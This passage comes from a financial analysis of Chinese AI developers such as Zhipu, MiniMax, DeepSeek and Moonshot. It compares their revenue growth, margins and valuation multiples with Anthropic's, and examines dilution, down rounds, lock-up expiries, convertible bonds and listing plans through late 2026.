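| Main Chinese developers together | $4 billion (December 2025) | $13 billion (August) | 16% |
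| OpenAI | $21 billion (start of 2026) | $40 billion (August) | 8% |

The combined Chinese figures come from Huxiu, whose total is somewhat larger than Rhodium's. By Huxiu's figures, the Chinese developers as a group grew about half as fast as Anthropic. Huxiu says their growth has sped up since June. This is true in dollars, as they added about $1.5 billion of ARR a month in July and August, up from about $0.7 billion a month last winter. But the percentage growth rate, which determines how quickly a multiple falls, was about 14% a month in both periods and higher in the spring between them.

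The strongest evidence of demand is that Zhipu raised prices and still sold far more. Its average API price rose 101% this year while token use grew more than fortyfold, according to Huxiu. Together, these should have multiplied revenue by about 80, but ARR rose only 22-fold. The figures may cover different periods, but if token use and ARR are both measured from January, revenue per token fell by nearly half. Customers may also have moved to cheaper models and discounted subscriptions, so that Zhipu earns less per token than its list prices.

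Zhipu could also have sold more in the spring if it had had more chips. Demand for its models rose tenfold after the release of GLM-5 in February, and the company limited sales of its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, to 500 places a day. It fully reopened the plan around the beginning of August, and sales rose more than 15-fold, according to 华尔街见闻's account of Zhipu's September 16 call with analysts. Some of August's growth was therefore a one-time gain from customers who had been waiting to buy.

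Foreign customers are another source of growth. Huxiu cites an estimate that Chinese developers now earn more than $2 billion a year abroad, and that Zhipu gets about 40% of its revenue there. Zhipu's overseas subscriptions cost nearly as much as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so not all of its foreign sales depend on low prices.

### How long would it take to reach Anthropic's multiple?

If Zhipu's valuation stayed the same, its ARR would have to grow 2.2-fold (46 ÷ 21) to bring its multiple down from 46 to Anthropic's 21. At 10% growth a month, that would take about eight months (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1).

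| Company and starting multiple | Growth needed | Months at 5% a month | Months at 10% | Months at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 46 | 2.2-fold | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Moonshot, 50 | 2.4-fold | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek, 163 | 7.8-fold | 42 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek, 74 (if its ARR is $1 billion) | 3.5-fold | 26 | 13 | 7 |

Even 5% a month is fast by ordinary standards, since it compounds to 80% a year. For Zhipu and Moonshot, though, any of the three rates would be a sharp slowdown from this year's average. DeepSeek's result depends mostly on which estimate of its ARR is right.

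Zhipu's own forecast implies a growth rate between the two faster ones. On the September call, management raised its ARR target for the end of 2026 from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. Company-wide ARR was $1.8 billion in the first half of September, so it would have to grow about 15% a month to reach the target. At $3 billion, a valuation of $74 billion would be 25 times ARR, and another month or two of growth at the same pace would bring the multiple to 21. The target isn't directly comparable with August's ARR because 华尔街见闻 describes the target as annualized orders, which can differ from the revenue Zhipu books.

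Zhipu's multiple had already fallen a long way by then, mainly because its share price had dropped, which left investors who bought at a valuation of $74 billion with paper losses. The shares closed at HK$720 on September 16, valuing the company at HK$335.2 billion ($43 billion), according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*. That was about 24 times its latest ARR. The shares rose 5.9% on the day Zhipu raised its forecast and 2.8% the next day, to HK$740, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast*.

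Anthropic's multiple is also falling. Its valuation of $965 billion was about 15 times its July ARR. Using 15 instead of 21 as the target adds three or four months to each result in the 10% column. Huxiu cites a New York Times report that Anthropic expected to pass $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, which implies growth of about 9% a month from July. If Anthropic grew at that rate, Zhipu grew by 10% a month and neither valuation changed, the gap between their multiples would hardly narrow. At 20% a month, Zhipu would need about a year to catch up.

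### Why would reaching the same multiple not be enough?

Zhipu's gross margin is 26%, compared with about 65% for Anthropic. Even at 21 times ARR, an investor would be paying $81 for each dollar of Zhipu's annual gross profit, compared with $32 for Anthropic's. For growth alone to bring Zhipu's figure down to $32, its ARR would have to rise 5.5-fold from August, to about $8.8 billion. At 10% a month, that would take 18 months, compared with eight to reach 21 times ARR.

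By the same test, DeepSeek would need to grow 11-fold, based on its July margin and Rhodium's multiple. MiniMax, whose multiple of ARR is already about the same as Anthropic's, would need to grow 3.4-fold.

Higher margins would help the companies justify their valuations sooner. Zhipu's management said that investing 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) in computing, with 60% of the capacity serving customers and the rest used for training, could produce revenue of 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) a year. That estimate assumes that the machines are always in use and that every customer pays full price. The gross margin on serving customers could in theory reach 80%, according to 吕.

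An 80% margin on 40 billion yuan of revenue leaves 8 billion yuan of costs. If those costs are fixed and the machines run at only half capacity, revenue falls to 20 billion yuan and the margin to 60%. If prices also halve, revenue falls to 10 billion yuan and the margin to 20%, slightly less than the 24.6% that Zhipu's API business earned in the first half of the year.

Issuing new shares also raises the required growth. Suppose Zhipu issues 20% more shares to pay for training and the share price doesn't change. Its valuation rises from $74 billion to $89 billion, and it then needs an ARR of $4.2 billion instead of $3.5 billion to be valued at 21 times ARR. The cash from the sale offsets this only until the company spends it. The effect has been small so far. Reported share prices and market capitalizations imply that the number of Zhipu shares rose by about 4% between late June and mid-September.

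Investors who pay 21 times revenue are betting on further growth. If a mature AI developer eventually kept 20% of its revenue as profit, 21 times revenue would be 105 times profit. For a $74 billion valuation to equal 25 times profit, a company would have to earn about $3 billion a year. At the same 20% profit margin, that would take $14.8 billion in revenue, nine times Zhipu's August ARR. The company would also need a much higher gross margin, because a gross margin of 26% would leave only six cents of each dollar of revenue for research, sales and administration after the 20% profit.

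### Will the AI developers go the way of the electric-car makers?

In *China's AI labs careen towards EV-style crunch*, published in February, Reuters Breakingviews columnist Robyn Mak predicted that the labs would face a crunch like the one that hit China's electric-car makers. Zhipu and MiniMax were then worth $63 billion together. Mak compared them to Nio, a Chinese electric-car maker that listed in New York in 2018 at about six times the previous year's sales. Nio's shares rose tenfold and then lost more than 90% as carmakers fought a price war and their losses deepened.

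Mak noted that Zhipu and MiniMax were worth more than 100 times the revenue that analysts expected over the next 12 months, which implies a forecast of less than about $630 million for the two combined. That forecast was much too low. By August their combined ARR was $2.4 billion, enough to bring in $630 million in just over three months.

Mak was wrong to doubt the revenue but has so far been right about the shares. Zhipu's mid-September valuation and MiniMax's late-August valuation total between $55 billion and $59 billion, slightly less than in February, although the companies' combined ARR had grown at least sixfold. Investors who bought in February had already paid for growth of that order.

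The price war has been less one-sided than Mak expected. *MiniMax高盛电话会* (董, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs saw a turning point in July, when DeepSeek announced higher prices for busy hours. Some developers had been selling at a gross margin of zero or less since late April. But by the end of July OpenAI was cutting prices, by 80% for its cheap GPT-5.6 Luna model, which makes it harder for Chinese developers to compete on price abroad.

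MiniMax also plans to charge less. 刘 (2026), in *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策*, reported that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said the company aimed to cut the cost of running its next model, M3.1, to about a third of M3's cost at launch and then lower prices to attract more use. Yan expects the gross margin to improve. If MiniMax passed the whole saving on to customers, it would have to sell about three times as many tokens to keep revenue level.

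MiniMax spent 2.5 times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $594 million at an annual rate. At its gross margin of 17.9%, it would need revenue of $3.3 billion a year to cover that spending. At Anthropic's margin, it would need $0.9 billion, slightly more than its August ARR. Both figures would be higher if research spending grew, which is likely because MiniMax is planning a much larger model, M3 Pro.

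More than 200 million people use ByteDance's Doubao chatbot every day, but it brings in less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day, according to Huxiu. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, earns an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising, so ByteDance can afford to keep Doubao free for years. Mak reports that Alibaba spent more than $400 million on a single Lunar New Year campaign for its Qwen chatbot. That was more than three times MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026.

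This pressure is strongest in consumer apps, which the start-ups depend on less and less. Businesses and developers now account for about 80% of MiniMax's ARR, according to 财经网's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026). They care more about how well a model works, but a lead in performance can be brief. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, and within about a month Moonshot released Kimi K3, another strong coding model.

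After GLM-5.2 came out, Zhipu had enough computing power to handle only about 10% of requests for the model, which is open-weight, and other companies running it served most of the rest. Zhipu said in September that its latest $5 billion of financing would pay for nearly 100,000 AI chips and that computing power was no longer the main short-term limit on growth. Rhodium Group also expected chip supplies to improve, with shipments of Nvidia's H200 from August, but warned that new US-China tensions could cut off access again.

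In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work, according to the news site The Record. Such a ban would probably cost the models' developers little at first, because American companies that download the models usually pay the developers nothing. It would do more damage if it also led American cloud companies to drop the models, since Zhipu and Moonshot are counting on a share of those companies' sales.

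Chinese developers have not yet taken much business from their American rivals. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, wrote in August that the growth of open models had not reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Nolan.

### What do the forecasts and the latest news favor?

Analysts' forecasts have been both too high and too low. 魏 (2026) reports in *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了* that Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 30% below Bloomberg's forecast of 1.35 billion yuan. Bank of America explained that GLM-5.2 came into wide use only from mid-June, too late to add much to first-half revenue. 魏 adds that investors had underestimated the price war and expected more revenue from custom installations.

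The late release explains part of the shortfall, because sales jumped in July and August. One investor had expected Zhipu's ARR to reach $1 billion to $1.5 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $1.5 billion in August.

In early July Goldman Sachs forecast that MiniMax's revenue would be $300 million in 2026, $880 million in 2027 and $2.47 billion in 2028. The 2026 forecast already looks too low. Even if sales stayed at August's level, MiniMax would book about $333 million from August to December, on top of $117 million in the first half. Management's target, an ARR of $1 billion by the end of the year, requires growth of less than 6% a month from August.

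Goldman also set a target price of HK$860 for MiniMax's shares, more than twice their price at the time. At that price, the company would be worth about $34 billion, or 14 times its forecast revenue for 2028. Even if revenue grows thirtyfold in three years, as forecast, the target is justified only if investors still accept a high multiple of revenue at the end of that period. By late August the shares had fallen to HK$314.

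The news from October and November is mostly about Zhipu's reach. On October 6 its shares rose more than 5% when Amazon's cloud service began offering GLM-5.3 and paying Zhipu based on usage. By November 17 more than 10 million developers had registered on its platform, according to headlines listed with 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026), a note on a fall in Zhipu's shares a week later. Both are good signs for sales, but they don't show how much customers are spending or whether margins have improved.

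The evidence so far favors the optimists on revenue, at least for Zhipu, but not yet on profit. Even growth may be hard to judge from Zhipu's full-year results. If ARR rises steadily to $3 billion by the end of December, 2026 revenue will be about $1.1 billion. If ARR stays at $1.8 billion from September, revenue will still be just under $1 billion. The gap would be much clearer in monthly sales at the end of the year, which would be about $250 million in the first case and $150 million in the second.

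## How can a high valuation complicate fundraising and listings?

A high valuation lets a company raise more money for each share it sells, but it can make the next sale harder if the share price has fallen by then. In July 2026, for example, Zhipu offered 19.8 million new shares for HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), as Cao reported. In September it sold slightly more shares for about half as much money, and by early December its share price had halved again.

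### Why do the start-ups depend on selling shares?

According to Rhodium, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. Huxiu notes that only the 2026 figure includes listings and later share sales, but the comparison is fair because none of the four was listed in 2025. Individual rounds and share sales reported in the press up to July total only about $19 billion, so Rhodium must have counted other deals, perhaps including Moonshot's August round.

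The start-ups could borrow cheaply if they got the same terms as the big Chinese technology groups. In 2025 Tencent paid a median of 2.8% on its long-term yuan loans, while the five largest American cloud groups paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks in September 2026.

Chinese groups could also sell more bonds, but Rhodium Group found that they had hardly used the bond market for AI. Huxiu explains that this is partly because bank loans require less disclosure. Banks also like data centers as collateral, because they can seize and sell them if the borrower doesn't pay. A model developer has much less collateral to offer, because most of its value lies in its researchers and it rents much of its computing power from other companies.

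State money doesn't fill the funding gap. Since 2023, government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14%. The government's direct share is about 30% in AI cloud services, but private investors provide most of the money for models and applications. State and private money are hard to separate, however, because new money for private funds comes mainly from state-backed investors, according to Caixin Global.

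DeepSeek can also draw on High-Flyer, but the hedge fund earns its profits by trading mainland Chinese shares, so this funding also depends on the stock market.

### What does a high valuation save the owners?

If a start-up raises $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion before the new money, investors get 3.8% of the company (2 ÷ 52). At $20 billion, they get 9.1% (2 ÷ 22). The existing owners' stakes shrink by the same percentage, which is called dilution. Three such rounds, each at the same valuation before the new money, would shrink their stakes by 11% at $50 billion and 25% at $20 billion.

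The difference in valuation can also affect who controls the company. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8% of its Beijing company, according to WireScreen. If Yang bought no new shares, raising $2 billion would reduce his stake to 49.8% at the higher valuation and 47.1% at the lower one. A founder can keep control with a smaller stake if some shares carry extra votes, as MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, does with less than a quarter of its shares.

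Zhipu's two share sales show how a higher share price reduces dilution. In July, the company raised HK$31.4 billion at HK$1,588 a share, and the buyers received about 4% of the company. The September price can be estimated from the number of shares. Zhipu had 487.6 million at the end of November, according to Z.AI's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), its monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange. That was roughly 22 million more than it would have had after the July sale. If all the extra shares came from the September sale, which raised about $2 billion, buyers paid about HK$720 a share. At that price, Zhipu would have had to issue 44 million new shares, or 9% of the company, to raise as much as it did in July.

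### Who can still afford to buy?

A higher valuation leaves new investors less to gain. An investor who bought into Moonshot at a $4 billion valuation at the end of 2025 needed it to reach $40 billion for a tenfold return, and within eight months Moonshot was seeking a valuation above that. For an investor who buys in at $50 billion, the same return would require a valuation of $500 billion, which was ByteDance's at the end of 2025. Venture funds rely on a few very large gains to make up for many failures, so they have less reason to join late rounds.

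The rounds have also become very large for the Chinese market. Peng reports that, according to Chinese outlets, DeepSeek was seeking around 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in October. All Chinese AI start-ups raised just over 110 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Yap notes that newly registered Chinese venture funds had 154 billion yuan under management in the first five months of the year. DeepSeek's round would equal about two-thirds of that.

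This leaves the start-ups dependent on a few large buyers. Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups that WireScreen calls China's AI tigers, and Alibaba in three, although both compete with them. But the big groups need their cash for their own AI plans. Tencent spent 59 billion yuan on capital investment and about 51 billion yuan on AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. The total is more than DeepSeek's entire planned funding round.

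### What happens in a down round?

If investors won't pay the old price, a private company can sell shares at a lower valuation, which is called a down round. Suppose a start-up has 1 billion shares priced at $50 each, and its latest investors paid $2 billion for 40 million of them. It then needs another $2 billion, but new investors value it at $30 billion before their investment. They pay $30 a share and get 6.25% of the company. The earlier investors' 40 million shares are now worth $1.2 billion, $0.8 billion less than they paid.

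Some investors negotiate protection against such a loss. The strongest form, a full ratchet, gives them enough extra shares to hold as many as if they had paid the new price. Their stake is then worth $2 billion again, and the other existing shareholders bear the $0.8 billion loss. If the new investors still get their 6.25%, the combined stake of the founder, staff and early investors falls from 90% to 87.5%.

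A milder and more common clause adjusts the old price according to how many cheaper shares the company issues. In this example, it would give the protected investors only about 1 million extra shares, because the new shares are few compared with the billion existing ones. So price protection does serious damage only if the clause is the strong form or the company has to raise a lot of money at a much lower price.

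This protection also helps only investors who paid more than the new price. If Moonshot's next round valued it at $30 billion, those who invested at valuations of $20 billion or less would have no claim. Claims could come only from investors who put in the $3.5 billion raised in the July round or who have invested since. Moonshot hasn't published its investors' terms, so the size of any claims is unknown.

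A staff option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price. An option to buy at $50 is worth exercising when the share is worth $80, but not when it is worth $30. If the share price falls below the fixed price, the company can replace the options with ones that have a lower fixed price, which dilutes the other shareholders, or risk losing employees to rivals.

A high valuation makes equity attractive to staff, but employees who join late have the most to lose if the valuation falls. This matters especially for DeepSeek, which took outside money partly to offer its staff equity, according to a venture investor who spoke to Caixin Global.

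Zhipu's staff hold share awards, which keep some value as long as the shares do. At the end of November, awards covering 1.2 million shares had not vested, so staff did not yet own those shares. They were worth about HK$870 million at the mid-September share price and half that in early December. Awards usually lapse when people leave, and those that lapsed in November covered only 9,004 shares. This gives no sign that many staff were leaving, although one month is a short period to judge by.

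### What if a company lists below its last private price?

A listing replaces the negotiated price with a market price. Suppose Moonshot listed at a valuation of $35 billion after selling shares privately at $50 billion. Ignoring dilution, the latest investors would have lost 30% on paper, the July investors would have broken even, and those who invested at $10 billion or less would have at least tripled their money.

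These groups would disagree about whether to go ahead with the listing. The early investors could accept $35 billion and still do very well, while the latest ones would rather wait for a better market. Contracts sometimes let late investors block a listing below an agreed price, or give them extra shares if one goes ahead. Waiting is also risky, because investors can often ask for their money back if the company hasn't listed by a certain date.

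The listing price matters more because investors have few other ways to sell. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026) found that sales of stakes in Chinese AI companies were recovering, but that investors could cash out only selectively and mostly within China.

A low listing price hurts late investors more than the company, which still raises money by selling new shares but gives up a larger stake in return. The main damage may come later, if investors who lost money refuse to join the next company's final private round.

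### What happened when Zhipu's lock-up expired?

Large gains also give early holders a reason to sell. On July 8 Zhipu's cornerstone investors became free to sell the 25.68 million shares they had bought in January for just under HK$3 billion. Only 11.74 million shares had been tradable until then, so the free float more than tripled.

Zhipu closed at about HK$1,825 that day, judging by the discount Cao gives for the new shares it offered that week. At that price, the cornerstone investors' shares were worth about HK$47 billion, nearly 16 times what they had paid. Selling a quarter of them would have put almost HK$12 billion of shares on the market. By comparison, about HK$9.3 billion of Zhipu's shares had traded during its surge on June 22, an unusually busy day.

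Zhipu's share price fell before its lock-up ended, but not immediately afterwards. It dropped 14.6% on July 6 and regained 5% the next morning, according to Chan (2026) in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*. Stevan Tam of the brokerage Fulbright Financial expected pressure from investors taking profits and companies selling new shares. Zhipu offered new shares at 13% below the market price within a day of the lock-up ending, but its existing shares rose as much as 9% on July 9, to HK$1,989.

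Investors had known the date of the first lock-up expiry since January, so those who feared it had time to sell beforehand. Lee argued in June that a first expiry is routine and couldn't by itself explain how far the shares had already fallen. The June rebound supports that argument, because the price more than doubled in ten days as the expiry approached.

By August, Zhipu's market capitalization was about $74 billion, which implies a share price of around HK$1,250, a third below the July 8 close. Selling by the cornerstone investors may have contributed to the fall, but no published record shows how much they sold.

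MiniMax's release freed 150 million of its 314 million shares, nearly half the company, while Zhipu's covered only 6%. Chan valued the two batches together at HK$90 billion. If Zhipu's accounted for about HK$47 billion of that, MiniMax's shares were trading at just under HK$290. They stood at HK$314 in late August, so MiniMax held its price despite the larger release, while Zhipu's shares fell. This may be because Zhipu's holders had made much larger gains, or because Zhipu's price had depended more on the shortage of shares.

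Zhipu may face a bigger test on January 8, 2027, a year after it listed. Chinese company law generally bars shareholders from selling shares issued before a listing during that first year. At the end of November, Zhipu had 263.1 million H-shares, the class that trades in Hong Kong. Excluding those it sold at and after the listing, roughly 180 million remain, about twice as many as the public can now trade. Another 224.5 million shares are unlisted and can't trade on the exchange in their present form.

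### How has fundraising gone since September?

Zhipu raised about $5 billion in September, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). About $2 billion came from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares at a set price. The company plans to spend the money on new models, computing power and a system that trains itself.

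Zhipu's September share sale resembled a down round, since the estimated price of HK$720 was less than half what buyers had paid in July. Zhipu still found buyers, but the lower valuation meant it had to sell more shares to raise a given amount.

Share prices have fallen a long way since then.

| Date (2026) | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| January, offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| May 29 | HK$1,993 (intraday high) | HK$840 (close) |
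| July 8 | about HK$1,825 | – |
| August 27 | – | HK$314 (midday) |
| September 16 | HK$720 | – |
| December 3, close | about HK$350 | about HK$132 |
| December 4, close | about HK$360 | about HK$155 |

The December prices are estimates. Now Finance's *【輪證泰度】MiniMax公布新模型M4 兩日飆逾六成* put Zhipu at about HK$400 on the morning of December 4, up about 14%, and gave a high of HK$195.8 for MiniMax. Zhipu closed up just over 2%, according to Eastmoney's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026). MiniMax rose nearly 48% in the morning and closed up more than 17%, according to Yicai's *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026). The estimates for MiniMax assume that the HK$195.8 high and the nearly 48% rise refer to the same peak.

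MiniMax ended the day slightly below its January offer price, even though the announcement of a new model, M4, had sent its shares up. Zhipu's shares were still worth three times their offer price, but investors who bought at HK$1,588 in July had lost about 77%.

At these prices Zhipu was worth about $22 billion, or 12 times its September ARR of $1.8 billion. MiniMax was worth about $6 billion, or 8 times its August ARR, assuming it had issued no new shares since July. Both multiples are lower than Anthropic's, which was 15 times its July ARR at its last round. They would be lower still if the two companies' sales have grown since. But relative to gross profit, Zhipu and MiniMax still look more expensive than Anthropic because their margins are much lower.

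Share prices have also been very volatile. Headlines collected with Securities Times' *港股智谱涨超12%* show Zhipu down more than 11% during the day on November 25, up more than 12% on November 26 and up more than 20% on November 27. MiniMax made similar moves. Companies usually sell new shares at a discount to the latest price, and Zhipu's discount was 13% in July. Buyers may want a bigger discount if the shares can fall more than 11% in a day.

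By October, investors had become less receptive to share sales. Shares of the chip company Biren fell 12% when it sought to raise about $510 million, according to a South China Morning Post headline in Peng's digest. In July, shares of Zhipu and the chip company Iluvatar CoreX had risen after similar announcements.

The November return of Zhipu (Z.AI) lists convertible bonds with a principal of 20.14 billion yuan ($3 billion) that pay no interest and fall due in 2027. A loan of that size at 4.4% interest would cost $132 million a year. Investors accepted no interest because they can convert the bonds into shares at HK$892.50 each and would gain if the share price rose above that.

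With the shares at about HK$360, bondholders have no reason to exchange their bonds for shares unless the price rises to about two and a half times that level. If it doesn't, Zhipu will have to repay them, though it may have enough left from the $9 billion in total it has raised since July. If it had to sell shares at HK$360 to repay the bonds, it would need to issue about 65 million, compared with 26 million if the holders converted. The bonds therefore postponed part of the cost of a falling share price.

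**Mainland listings.** Both listed start-ups planned to sell A-shares, which trade in mainland China, while prices were high. MiniMax said in late May that it was exploring a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Zhipu announced in early June that it wanted to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion). Lee notes that Zhipu didn't specify an exchange, but later that month The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026) reported that the company was aiming for Shanghai.

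Zhipu's return for November lists only H-shares and unlisted shares, so the company hadn't issued any A-shares by then. Its share price has fallen during the delay, so it would now have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. If mainland buyers paid the same price as those in Hong Kong, Zhipu would have had to sell about 3.5% of the company to raise 15 billion yuan at the June 12 price of HK$1,097. At HK$360, it would have to sell about 9%.

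The mainland market has also weakened. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on the STAR Market, fell 43% between late July and November 20, according to the New York Times report that Stan covered. That week the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting data centers abroad to get around chip restrictions. Tencent and Alibaba warned that the new rules would slow their growth in AI.

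In July, Gordon reported that DeepSeek could list on the STAR Market as early as the second quarter of 2027. In October, the company was raising at least $12 billion privately, with Tencent's backing. According to Peng, CNBC's sources described a plan to double the round to as much as $15 billion.

If DeepSeek raised $12 billion at its target valuation of $74 billion before the new money, its owners would give up 14% of the company. At the $44 billion it discussed with investors in the spring, they would have given up 21%. The higher valuation helps the owners, as long as investors agree to it. But the new investors would then need DeepSeek to list at more than $86 billion to make a profit, on a market that has just fallen sharply.

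In July, Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months. China Money Network later reported that Moonshot had filed for a listing and hoped to raise $3 billion. At a valuation of $50 billion, the owners would give up about 6% of the company to raise that amount.

Buyers in Hong Kong can compare Moonshot's price with Zhipu's. At 12 times ARR, Moonshot would need an ARR of about $4 billion to be worth $50 billion, and it had about $1 billion in August. It could have reached $4 billion by December if it had kept growing 47% a month, but at 20% a month it would have had only about $2 billion. Investors might pay more for Moonshot than for Zhipu if its margins are better, but Moonshot hasn't published them.

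Other companies will be trying to raise money at the same time. Kuaishou has reportedly chosen banks to list its video business, Kling, which hopes to raise more than $1 billion. In the spring, Caixin Global put Kling's valuation at over $20 billion, about two-thirds of Kuaishou's total value at the time. Together, Kling, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu's mainland listing would need at least $18 billion.

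### Which of these obstacles come from the valuation?

Some of the start-ups' difficulties would disappear if they accepted a lower price, but others would remain.

| Obstacle | Main cause | Would a lower valuation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Venture funds see too little left to gain | Valuation | Yes |
| Late investors could lose money at a listing | Valuation | Yes, for future investors |
| Early holders want to take large profits | Valuation | Partly |
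| Banks want collateral | Few physical assets | No |
| State money favors chips | Industrial policy | No |
| American investors can't take part | US and Chinese rules | No |
| A Hong Kong listing needs Beijing's approval | Listing rules | No |
| Few Chinese investors can fund a large round | Size of the market | Slightly |

High valuations aren't the only reason foreign money is scarce. According to ChinaTalk, funds that invest in dollars raised nearly 14% of the money going into Chinese venture funds in 2021 and barely 1% by early 2025, well before the valuations of 2026. In October 2026 the United States imposed its first fine for breaking its rules on investment abroad, over a deal involving Chinese robotics and AI. DeepSeek's first outside round was closed to all foreign investors, according to several people who spoke to Caixin Global, so a lower valuation would not have let them in.

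Mainland exchanges offer access to Chinese savers but only limited access to foreign funds, while the reverse is true in Hong Kong. Chinese regulators treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one, so a mainland company needs their approval first. Gordon notes that approval may be hard to get for companies working on strategic technologies. Companies that Beijing regards as national champions tend to list on the mainland, at least at first, which may explain DeepSeek's choice of the mainland.

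A high valuation is easier to sustain where investors have more money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bamboo Works, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups. The two figures come from different datasets, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. OpenAI and Anthropic were worth far more than any Chinese start-up and still found investors. OpenAI could also put off its listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company wouldn't go public in 2026 and didn't feel under financial pressure.

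The fall in MiniMax's shares also suggests that high multiples don't fully explain the share-price losses. MiniMax's multiple of ARR was similar to Anthropic's in August, yet its shares lost about half their value by December. Zhipu's shares fell by a similar proportion after mid-September. A general market decline probably accounts for much of both falls. But Zhipu's shares had already fallen by more than 60% between early July and mid-September, so its higher valuation may have made its total loss worse.

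Yap's commentary in Fortune recommended more varied sources of funding, which China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026) summarizes as listings, private loans, revenue sharing and borrowing against shares. Private lenders tend to prefer larger, more established companies, so private loans may be of little use to younger start-ups. Yap's firm, EquitiesFirst, lends against shares, so it could gain from the last suggestion.

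Such loans would leave founders and early investors even more exposed to the share price. By December 4, someone who had borrowed half the value of their Zhipu shares in mid-September would have owed about as much as the shares were worth. Well before then, a lender would normally have demanded more collateral or sold the shares, and a sale would have added to the selling as the price fell.
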